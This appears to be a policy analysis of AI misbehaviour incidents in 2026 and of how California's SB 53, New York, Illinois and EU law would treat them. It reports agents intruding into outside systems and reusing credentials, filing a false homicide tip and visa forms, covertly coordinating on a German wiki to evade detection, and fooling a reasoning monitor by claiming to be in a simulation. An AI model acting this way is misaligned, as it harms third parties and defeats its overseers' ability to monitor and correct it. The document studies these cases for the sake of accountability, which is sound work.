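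Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that nobody had looked before because the company's monitoring of its own coding agents was more developed than its monitoring of tests, especially tests built by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. A developer that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has only about a one in four chance of reading any of six bad ones, and the reviewer must then recognise it as bad. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its training environments, where human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

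Nothing in this explanation points to lawyers discouraging a search. Anthropic had put its effort elsewhere, much as OpenAI had.

### The larger search and the fourth incident

To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts in July, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic had asked to investigate, though they might have found it anyway. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Until then, the earliest known intrusion was from April.

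Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of which were not customers' conversations. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many from other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and, as Anthropic reported on 9 September, no others of similar or worse severity.

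### What the counts can tell about a rate

Dividing incidents by transcripts does not give a reliable rate, because the result varies greatly with the set of transcripts searched. The July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The larger search found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, even though Anthropic had found another incident between the two searches, presumably because most of the added transcripts came from tasks that gave an agent little opportunity to break into anything.

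Calculating a meaningful rate requires knowing how many runs gave the agent that opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came closer to such a rate in a hacking test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and the figure describes one exercise with the usual safeguards off. It also counts any unsanctioned action, a broader category than intrusion.

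Anthropic's own reconstructions produced even higher figures. In a simulated version of the faulty test, which researchers built to bring out the behaviour, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The published figures for Anthropic's models therefore range from one in 69 million to about 80%, and none of them measures how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

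The number of incidents is uncertain too, because a search can only give a minimum. A search misses an incident if nobody opens the transcript, as happened in July, or if the reviewer reads it and sees nothing wrong. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor also accepted this.

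The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these four before it ran the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident would be.

### The false tip and the visa forms

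Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later on 9 October, describes a different sort of incident. Agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four intrusions. These incidents are compatible with the September result, which concerned cases as severe as an intrusion, but a reader in September could easily have taken that result to mean that little was left to find.

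The best-known case took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the agent wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

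This case would have been hard for an automated search to find. The agent roughly followed Anthropic's instruction to make up a task and perform it. The problem was that it did so on a live police site, so a reviewer looking for disobedience or hacking might have passed over the transcript.

In the other case, a test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the US State Department's public form, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised its systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the forms were incomplete and that the agent turned to the real site after practice environments failed to load. This fits Anthropic's general explanation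 that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it tends to work around the obstacle instead of stopping.

The table shows the clocks for all of Anthropic's dated incidents. The late-September detection date for the last two comes from the White House's statement.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three July-disclosed intrusions (April) | 3 to 4 months | 3 days | 3 days |
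| Fourth intrusion (January) | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks, together with the next stage | Published 9 September |
| False homicide tip (18 July) | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 days |
| First visa application (May) | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Philadelphia's police were angry that they had heard nothing for months. They said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to police. The police waited 81 days to be told. A rule requiring Anthropic to notify them within three days of discovery would have shortened the wait by only 4 to 13 days, because most of it passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

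It is still fair to ask Anthropic about the part of the delay it controlled. It told the victims of the July intrusions within three days but took at least twice as long to report the tip and the visa forms. It may have seen less urgency because no stolen credentials were in circulation, or it may have needed time to sort through more cases. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, which responded by telling all AI companies that disclosing such incidents was "not optional".

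Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report. It said that names could expose weaknesses in their systems and that organisations had asked not to be named, and it left out some detail for the same reasons. Two of the names became public anyway. The Philadelphia police, whom Anthropic had told on 7 October that a report was coming, issued a statement before it appeared, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The State Department's role became known through Curi and colleagues. Victims can have good reasons for wanting anonymity, but anonymity also suits a developer that expects criticism, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of these explains why a report lacks detail.

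### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI's agents left some of their traces in public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts an early September Reuters report that thousands of agents had used a dormant German programming wiki, DseWiki, as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Willison dates the first posts there to 24 May, after test edits on another wiki on 11 May. Two researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

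OpenAI already knew about its agents' activity on a German wiki and had kept quiet for weeks before it became public, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, and Stan both report. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity as undetected until late August, which is true only of outsiders. This was the more familiar kind of underreporting, in which the developer knows about an incident and the public does not. After the story came out, OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

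Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* cites Reuters' report that some employees wanted to investigate the wiki incident closely but met resistance from colleagues, including the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. If Reuters is right, this is closer than anything at Anthropic to a chilling effect, in which fear of legal consequences suppresses useful enquiry. But lawyers can object to an investigation for reasons other than lawsuits, such as its cost or a wish to control who runs it.

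OpenAI kept its promise on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on episodes from the previous six months. OpenAI had been publishing research on misalignment for longer than six months, but it introduced this regular process only after outsiders had exposed a case it had kept private.

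Within days, researchers had found agent activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before and some from after the period that the first report covered (Fortune, 2026). One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found agents collecting exposed access keys from the open web and reusing them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, examined its own sites and announced on 5 October that it had found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation found no evidence of compromised systems or data.

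Volunteers can check each other's work on public traces, and the wiki researchers published their data. But their method finds only agents that write where the public can read, so it would miss an intrusion into a private database, such as the one Opus 4.7 carried out. Attribution is also uncertain, because Wikimedia says only that it believes OpenAI operated the agents. And an organisation has to think to look for agents in its records. Wikimedia did so about five months after the May outage, when other cases were already in the news.

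### Estimating the size of the gap

Most public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the press, which makes them a poor way to measure underreporting. They could not have included the January intrusion before September, or the wiki case before Reuters reported it. A rise in entries may reflect more misbehaviour, more searching or more interest from editors.

They also make mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, which has two entries for the wiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. Counting the entries by these dates would give one incident in 2023 and another in 2024, although there was only one, in 2026.

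The largest estimate comes from inside the industry. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. The companies had described only a few dozen cases, but the larger figure includes any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm in the real world.

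A rough calculation makes the estimate of 20,000 believable but not alarming. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs, and Mills's sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Escape was the only solution to those tests, so ordinary runs should produce fewer attempts, though the sources also counted many other kinds of behaviour. The estimate is better evidence of how much material companies have to sort through than of how many reportable incidents they have hidden.

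### If the duty covers only known incidents

A reporting duty that applies only to incidents a developer knows about puts the greatest burden on the developer that searches hardest. Suppose two developers run the same number of tests. One has 10 incidents, finds 80% of them and discloses eight. The other has 40, finds 10% and discloses four. A regulator, journalist or customer who compares the disclosures will think the second developer is twice as safe, although its agents misbehaved four times as often.

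Anthropic's October report shows how searching its own records can expose a developer to criticism it would otherwise have avoided. The company drew criticism from the police and a public rebuke from the White House over events that had done little damage, and the police, at least, would probably never have known about the tip if Anthropic had not searched. Anthropic still had reasons to search. OpenAI's disclosure had shown what might be in the records, METR was about to read some of them, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has reason to learn about such things early.

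In its August review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside systems, and began fixing them. A law triggered by unauthorised access to someone else's system would not have required Anthropic to report any of these near misses.

One partial remedy is to make developers publish how they searched as well as what they found. They would report how many transcripts they had, how they chose which to read, what they looked for and how well the method caught known cases. Anthropic published much of this in September. With those figures, a reader can at least see that finding four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a different kind of result from finding none in an unstated number.

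A legislator could go further and start the clock when a reasonable search would have found the incident, so that a developer would gain nothing by not looking. But it would be hard to say what was reasonable at the time. A review of 141,006 transcripts within a few days would have seemed thorough to most people in July, but it missed the intrusion from January.

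## What AI reporting laws required in these cases

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. Only California's was in force in July 2026, and a state official said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its reporting threshold. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in nearly the same words, so their laws probably would not have required a report either. The EU's reporting duty comes closer to covering the intrusion, but whether it does is open to dispute.

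### Who must report, and what

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

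Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", but the state can fine only a large one for failing to do so. For a smaller developer, the concealment penalty under this law is zero. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. a death or physical injury caused by somebody accessing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorisation;
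2. harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality;
3. a death or physical injury caused by a loss of control over a frontier model;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

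The other two laws are New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Both use the same four categories and the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, and differ from it mainly on timing and penalties. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives New York's reporting rules as they will stand from 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

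| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
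| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York legislators won the "reasonable belief" wording as a concession from the governor, who had proposed to follow California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California's law and the governor's proposal required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. In New York and Illinois, a developer with good grounds to suspect an incident will have to report it before being sure that it happened.

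### What a report contains and who sees it

California's reporting form has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can meet these requirements without explaining the cause, the delay before detection or any earlier warning. It may amend the report when it learns more, but SB 53 does not require it to. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face gave more detail than the form requires, though several experts found it insufficient. None of the three reporting sections requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent harmed.

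All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. Otherwise, it publishes only anonymised totals once a year. So few companies train models of this size that the totals may have to reveal very little to stay anonymous.

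The exemptions stop a journalist from requesting a report, but not a plaintiff from seeking the developer's copy in discovery. Each law also preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Reporting therefore does not reduce D, the cost of disclosure in the inequality set out earlier.

Only a state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private claims based on a violation. Hugging Face could not have used these laws to sue over a missing report. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. By contrast, a separate California rule bars a defendant from blaming the autonomy of its AI.

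The penalties are small compared with the likely cost of litigation. From 2027, a developer that doesn't report an incident to any of the three states could owe $3 million, rather than the $1 million in the earlier example. If disclosure costs $20 million, the higher penalty makes disclosing cheaper than staying silent once the incident has about an 87% chance of surfacing anyway, rather than 95%. Neither penalty would give a developer much reason to disclose an intrusion that the victim has not noticed.

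SB 53 has two other provisions that could bring an incident to light. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An incident below the reporting threshold could appear in these summaries. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that requiring companies to report on assessments without setting minimum requirements for them encourages companies to skip the assessments or do them badly.

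### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the July intrusion clearly falls outside them. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and neither occurred, so they don't apply even if OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The catastrophic-risk category lists autonomous cyberattacks, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near its $1 billion threshold. The computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested afterwards were worth $100 million and were for building defences, not compensation.

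The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena, who wrote in July and had only the early accounts, found every part of it open to doubt.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls when they took over the internal service they used as a message board, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. Using somebody else's credentials is closer to deception, because it involves posing as an authorised user. Where the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, though, the agents were deceiving Hugging Face, and the category covers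 only deception of the developer.

The exclusion for evaluations depends on what "this behaviour" means. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena argue that it was not designed to elicit deception, let alone an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. A developer's lawyer would describe the behaviour more broadly, as getting past security controls, which is what the test asked the agents to do.

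Arnold and Llerena think the hardest part to show would be that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Greater hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss is far from mass harm. The case for an increase is somewhat stronger than they allow. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, within a month, OpenAI also said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it paused some work on the model. Still, the incident itself has to demonstrate the increase, and SB 53 gives no baseline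 for measuring one.

A report is due only if every element is present, so doubt about each element lowers the chance that one was required. If a court had a 60% chance of finding for the state on each of the three contested points (deception, the evaluation exclusion and increased risk), and those findings were independent, the chance of it finding for the state on all three would be about 22%. A company lawyer could therefore advise in good faith that no report was required.

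The state reached the same view. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This was an official's answer at a hearing rather than a ruling, and it came 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report. But a company is unlikely to file a report that the receiving office has said it does not require. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047.

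If California's law had covered the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. Under a 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made the news public sooner.

A broader trigger could have made more difference in June. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours what its responders found on 27 June, the state would have heard about the message board by 30 June, 11 days before the first confirmed access to Hugging Face's production systems. Under a 15-day rule, the report could have arrived on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. An earlier report would not have stopped the test by itself, and the emergency office might not have seen why it mattered. But a week before the tests resumed, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down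 what had happened and decide what it meant.

### The Philadelphia tip under SB 53

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is a much easier case. It caused no death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. The message was deceptive, but the agent aimed it at the police rather than Anthropic, and was roughly following Anthropic's instructions when it wrote the message. A false entry in a web form is also very weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

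The duty may not have applied to the model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and a smaller model may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models below that level, but does not require them to.

The more serious intrusions Anthropic found in its records were not reportable either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that none of the summer's disclosed breakouts triggered California's law. In the attack on users of the Python registry PyPI, for example, the model appears to have believed it was in a simulation, so it is hard to argue that it was deceiving its developer. The White House told AI companies in October that disclosing such incidents was "not optional", but none of the three state laws would have required it.

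### A trigger that depends on the answer

The deception category is somewhat circular. A developer has to report when a model has deceived it in a way that demonstrates increased risk. But developers usually discover the deception and the increased risk through an investigation, and one purpose of a reporting duty is to get the results of that investigation to the state. Arnold and Llerena argue that it makes little sense to require this information before a report, because incident reporting is supposed to produce it.

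If an agent uses an unauthorised route to the internet, the developer can see the connection in its logs within minutes. To decide whether the agent was deceptive, staff may have to read its reasoning, compare that with what it reported to them, and run the test again under different conditions. To decide whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, they would need to know how hard the environment was to escape, how often other models do the same thing and what else this model could do. Outside experts were still asking OpenAI for these and other details weeks after its first post.

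The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois only partly solves the problem. A developer can report on incomplete evidence, but it still needs facts that support a belief in every element. If it stops investigating once it learns that the agent reached the internet, it may never find those facts. A company that would rather not report therefore has a reason to fix the fault quickly without investigating the agent's motives.

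The required content strengthens this incentive. A developer filing under the deception category must explain why the incident qualifies, which in effect means stating in writing that its model deceived it, got around its controls and demonstrated a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. If a similar agent later harms somebody, that document would be strong evidence that the developer could have foreseen the harm. A report that an agent had entered an outside company's server on a given date would also help a plaintiff, but the developer would not be admitting in it that the model was dangerous.

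Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. They suggest also covering events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Their test would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. But it relies on judgement, since developers may disagree over what was unexpected, and a company that has seen many escapes could describe the next one as routine. A trigger based on unauthorised access to an outside system would be narrower but simpler to apply.

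Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois, the agencies' annual reports must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

### The case for a high threshold

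California's legislators deliberately chose a high bar. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", and legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

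The volume of reports is a concern. Companies and researchers were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes in 2026. If 20,000 of these reached one agency in a year and each took half an hour to read, reading them would take about six full-time staff. If each needed a day of enquiries, the agency would need about 90, which is a lot for a state emergency office.

More reports can also make the important ones harder to find. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 are serious, and reviewers flag 95% of the serious reports for closer study and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Of the roughly 1,018 flagged reports, only 19 would be serious, which is fewer than one in fifty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape California's approach for years.

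These arguments are good against requiring a report of every odd transcript, but weaker against requiring one only for unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. Most of the 20,000 episodes would not meet that test, because the figure includes failed attempts and deliberate provocations. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four intrusions, and an agency could read reports on all four in a morning.

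The form needs only a date and a few sentences, so the paperwork does not justify the current threshold either. Legal exposure and the work of deciding whether an incident qualifies are greater burdens, and a complicated threshold adds to that work. Arnold and Llerena propose brief reports for a wide range of incidents and detailed ones for a narrow range. Developers could send a simple notice while they are still containing an incident and a full account later. For less urgent matters, they could file periodic reports with combined, anonymised details, so that they are not punished for looking for incidents.

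### OpenAI's request to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 its global affairs team published a LinkedIn post asking California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

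The monitoring proposal addresses a weakness in all three state laws, which require developers to report incidents they discover but not to look for them. However, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, proposing that the law cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

The word "could" makes the wording broader than any of SB 53's harm categories, because it would include near misses. But the conduct must threaten both the security controls and confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify, as would the case in which Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a live database. The Philadelphia tip would not, because anyone can fill in a public form. The German wiki case would probably not qualify either, because the agents were writing on pages open to the public. OpenAI had not yet disclosed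 that case, though the wording may have nothing to do with it.

Constantin describes the request as extending the law to models still in training. SB 53 already partly covers such models, since it applies to developers that have only begun training a model and its report form includes a question about internal use. It did not cover the July intrusion because of how it defines an incident, and requiring earlier monitoring would not change that unless that definition changed too.

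Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" by adding costs that established companies can bear but newcomers cannot. He also accepts that the protections may be needed. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs when it opposed state requirements in 2025. SB 53's thresholds limit the problem for now, since a start-up that never trains a model with 10^26 operations has no duty to report, and one with revenues below $500 million cannot incur the penalty. The rules would burden newcomers more if California lowered those thresholds.

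California appears not to have amended SB 53's definition of an incident by early December. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four other Californian bills that were awaiting the governor's decision. Nair (2026) lists their subjects as independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and AI-assisted biological threats. None of these concerns what triggers an incident report. In November, Singer and colleagues still said that California needed, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

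### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

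A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Like three of California's four categories, this definition requires harm, so it excludes near misses. But serious harm to one person's health is enough, harm to property doesn't have to reach a billion dollars, and nobody has to decide whether the model was deceptive.

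The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The deadline for a first report depends on the outcome, and runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Outcome | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
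| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period can start once there is a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the outcome. The first report should cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have analysed the root cause and looked for related patterns, including near misses. These reports contain far more than the short statement California requires. Staging them also eases the circularity problem, because the company can report the event first and explain it later.

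The July intrusion fits the Code's five-day category well because it was a cyberattack that reached production systems and took credentials. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July. That report would have had to describe a chain of events that OpenAI did not publish in full until 26 August.

It is less certain that the attack meets the definition in the Act itself, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code cannot widen that definition, so OpenAI could argue that a breach counts only if it also led to one of the listed harms. The attack did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, so the Commission would have to rely on serious harm to property, or on a breach of data protection rules if the agents took Europeans' personal data.

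OpenAI might also invoke the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, since one of the two models was unreleased. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's live systems is plainly operating in those conditions, even if nobody intended it to. These cases have also not settled how far the duty extends to a victim outside the EU.

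The Philadelphia tip would not have been reportable in Europe either, because it caused none of the listed harms and submitting a public form is not a cybersecurity breach.

The Code is more reassuring about fault than the American laws. Its signatories recognise in the preamble that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 has no equivalent sentence. The protection is modest, because a preamble to a voluntary code does not stop a claimant from relying on the facts in a report, and a court can find negligence without any admission. The sentence may still make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve a candid account.

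The Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If disclosing an incident cost that company €20 million, disclosure would be cheaper on average than risking the maximum fine whenever the incident had more than about a 3% chance of surfacing. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing report, but even a fiftieth of it would be €12 million.

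## Data breach notification law as a model

A company that lets customers' personal data leak usually has to tell them, even if nobody has been harmed yet. This threshold is far lower than the one in the AI reporting laws, where most categories of incident require a death, an injury or very large damage. Breach laws are also more than twenty years old, so researchers have had time to measure some of their effects.

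### How breach notification works

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002. By 2018 every other state and the District of Columbia had one (Vaaler and Greenwood, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, 2023). The customer's home state determines which law applies, so a company with customers across the country may have to follow dozens of laws after a single breach. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set a common rule since 2018.

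A typical American breach notification law applies when somebody acquires computerised personal information without authorisation. Personal information usually means a name combined with another identifier, such as a social security, driving licence or bank account number. This trigger is fairly objective because a company can check the stolen files against the statute's list of identifiers.

The boundary between access and acquisition is still a little blurred. Vaaler and Greenwood classify 33 of the 51 laws as depending on acquisition, 14 on access, and four on misuse or the risk of it. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) counts only three states where access is enough to trigger notification. The difference is probably because many statutes mention both access and acquisition.

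The table compares the main elements. The counts of states come from Bisogni and colleagues and date from 2017.

| Element | California | US states in general | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal information | Mostly the same | Loss, alteration or disclosure of any personal data, or access to it |
| Exception for low risk of harm | None | 39 states | No report if a risk to people is unlikely |
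| Encryption exemption | Yes, unless the key was taken too | Easiest to obtain in 30 states | No notice to individuals if the data is unreadable |
| Recipients | Residents, and the attorney general if more than 500 are affected | Residents; the attorney general in 22 states; credit agencies in 31 | The data protection authority, and individuals at high risk |
| Deadline | 30 days from discovery | Usually "without unreasonable delay" | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |

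Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that the state's 30-day deadline for notifying residents took effect in January 2026, and that a company may take longer if the police need it to or if it is still working out the scope of the breach. The company must notify the attorney general within 15 days of notifying residents, according to LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025). A company that holds data for somebody else must notify the data's owner, who then has 30 days to notify the people affected.

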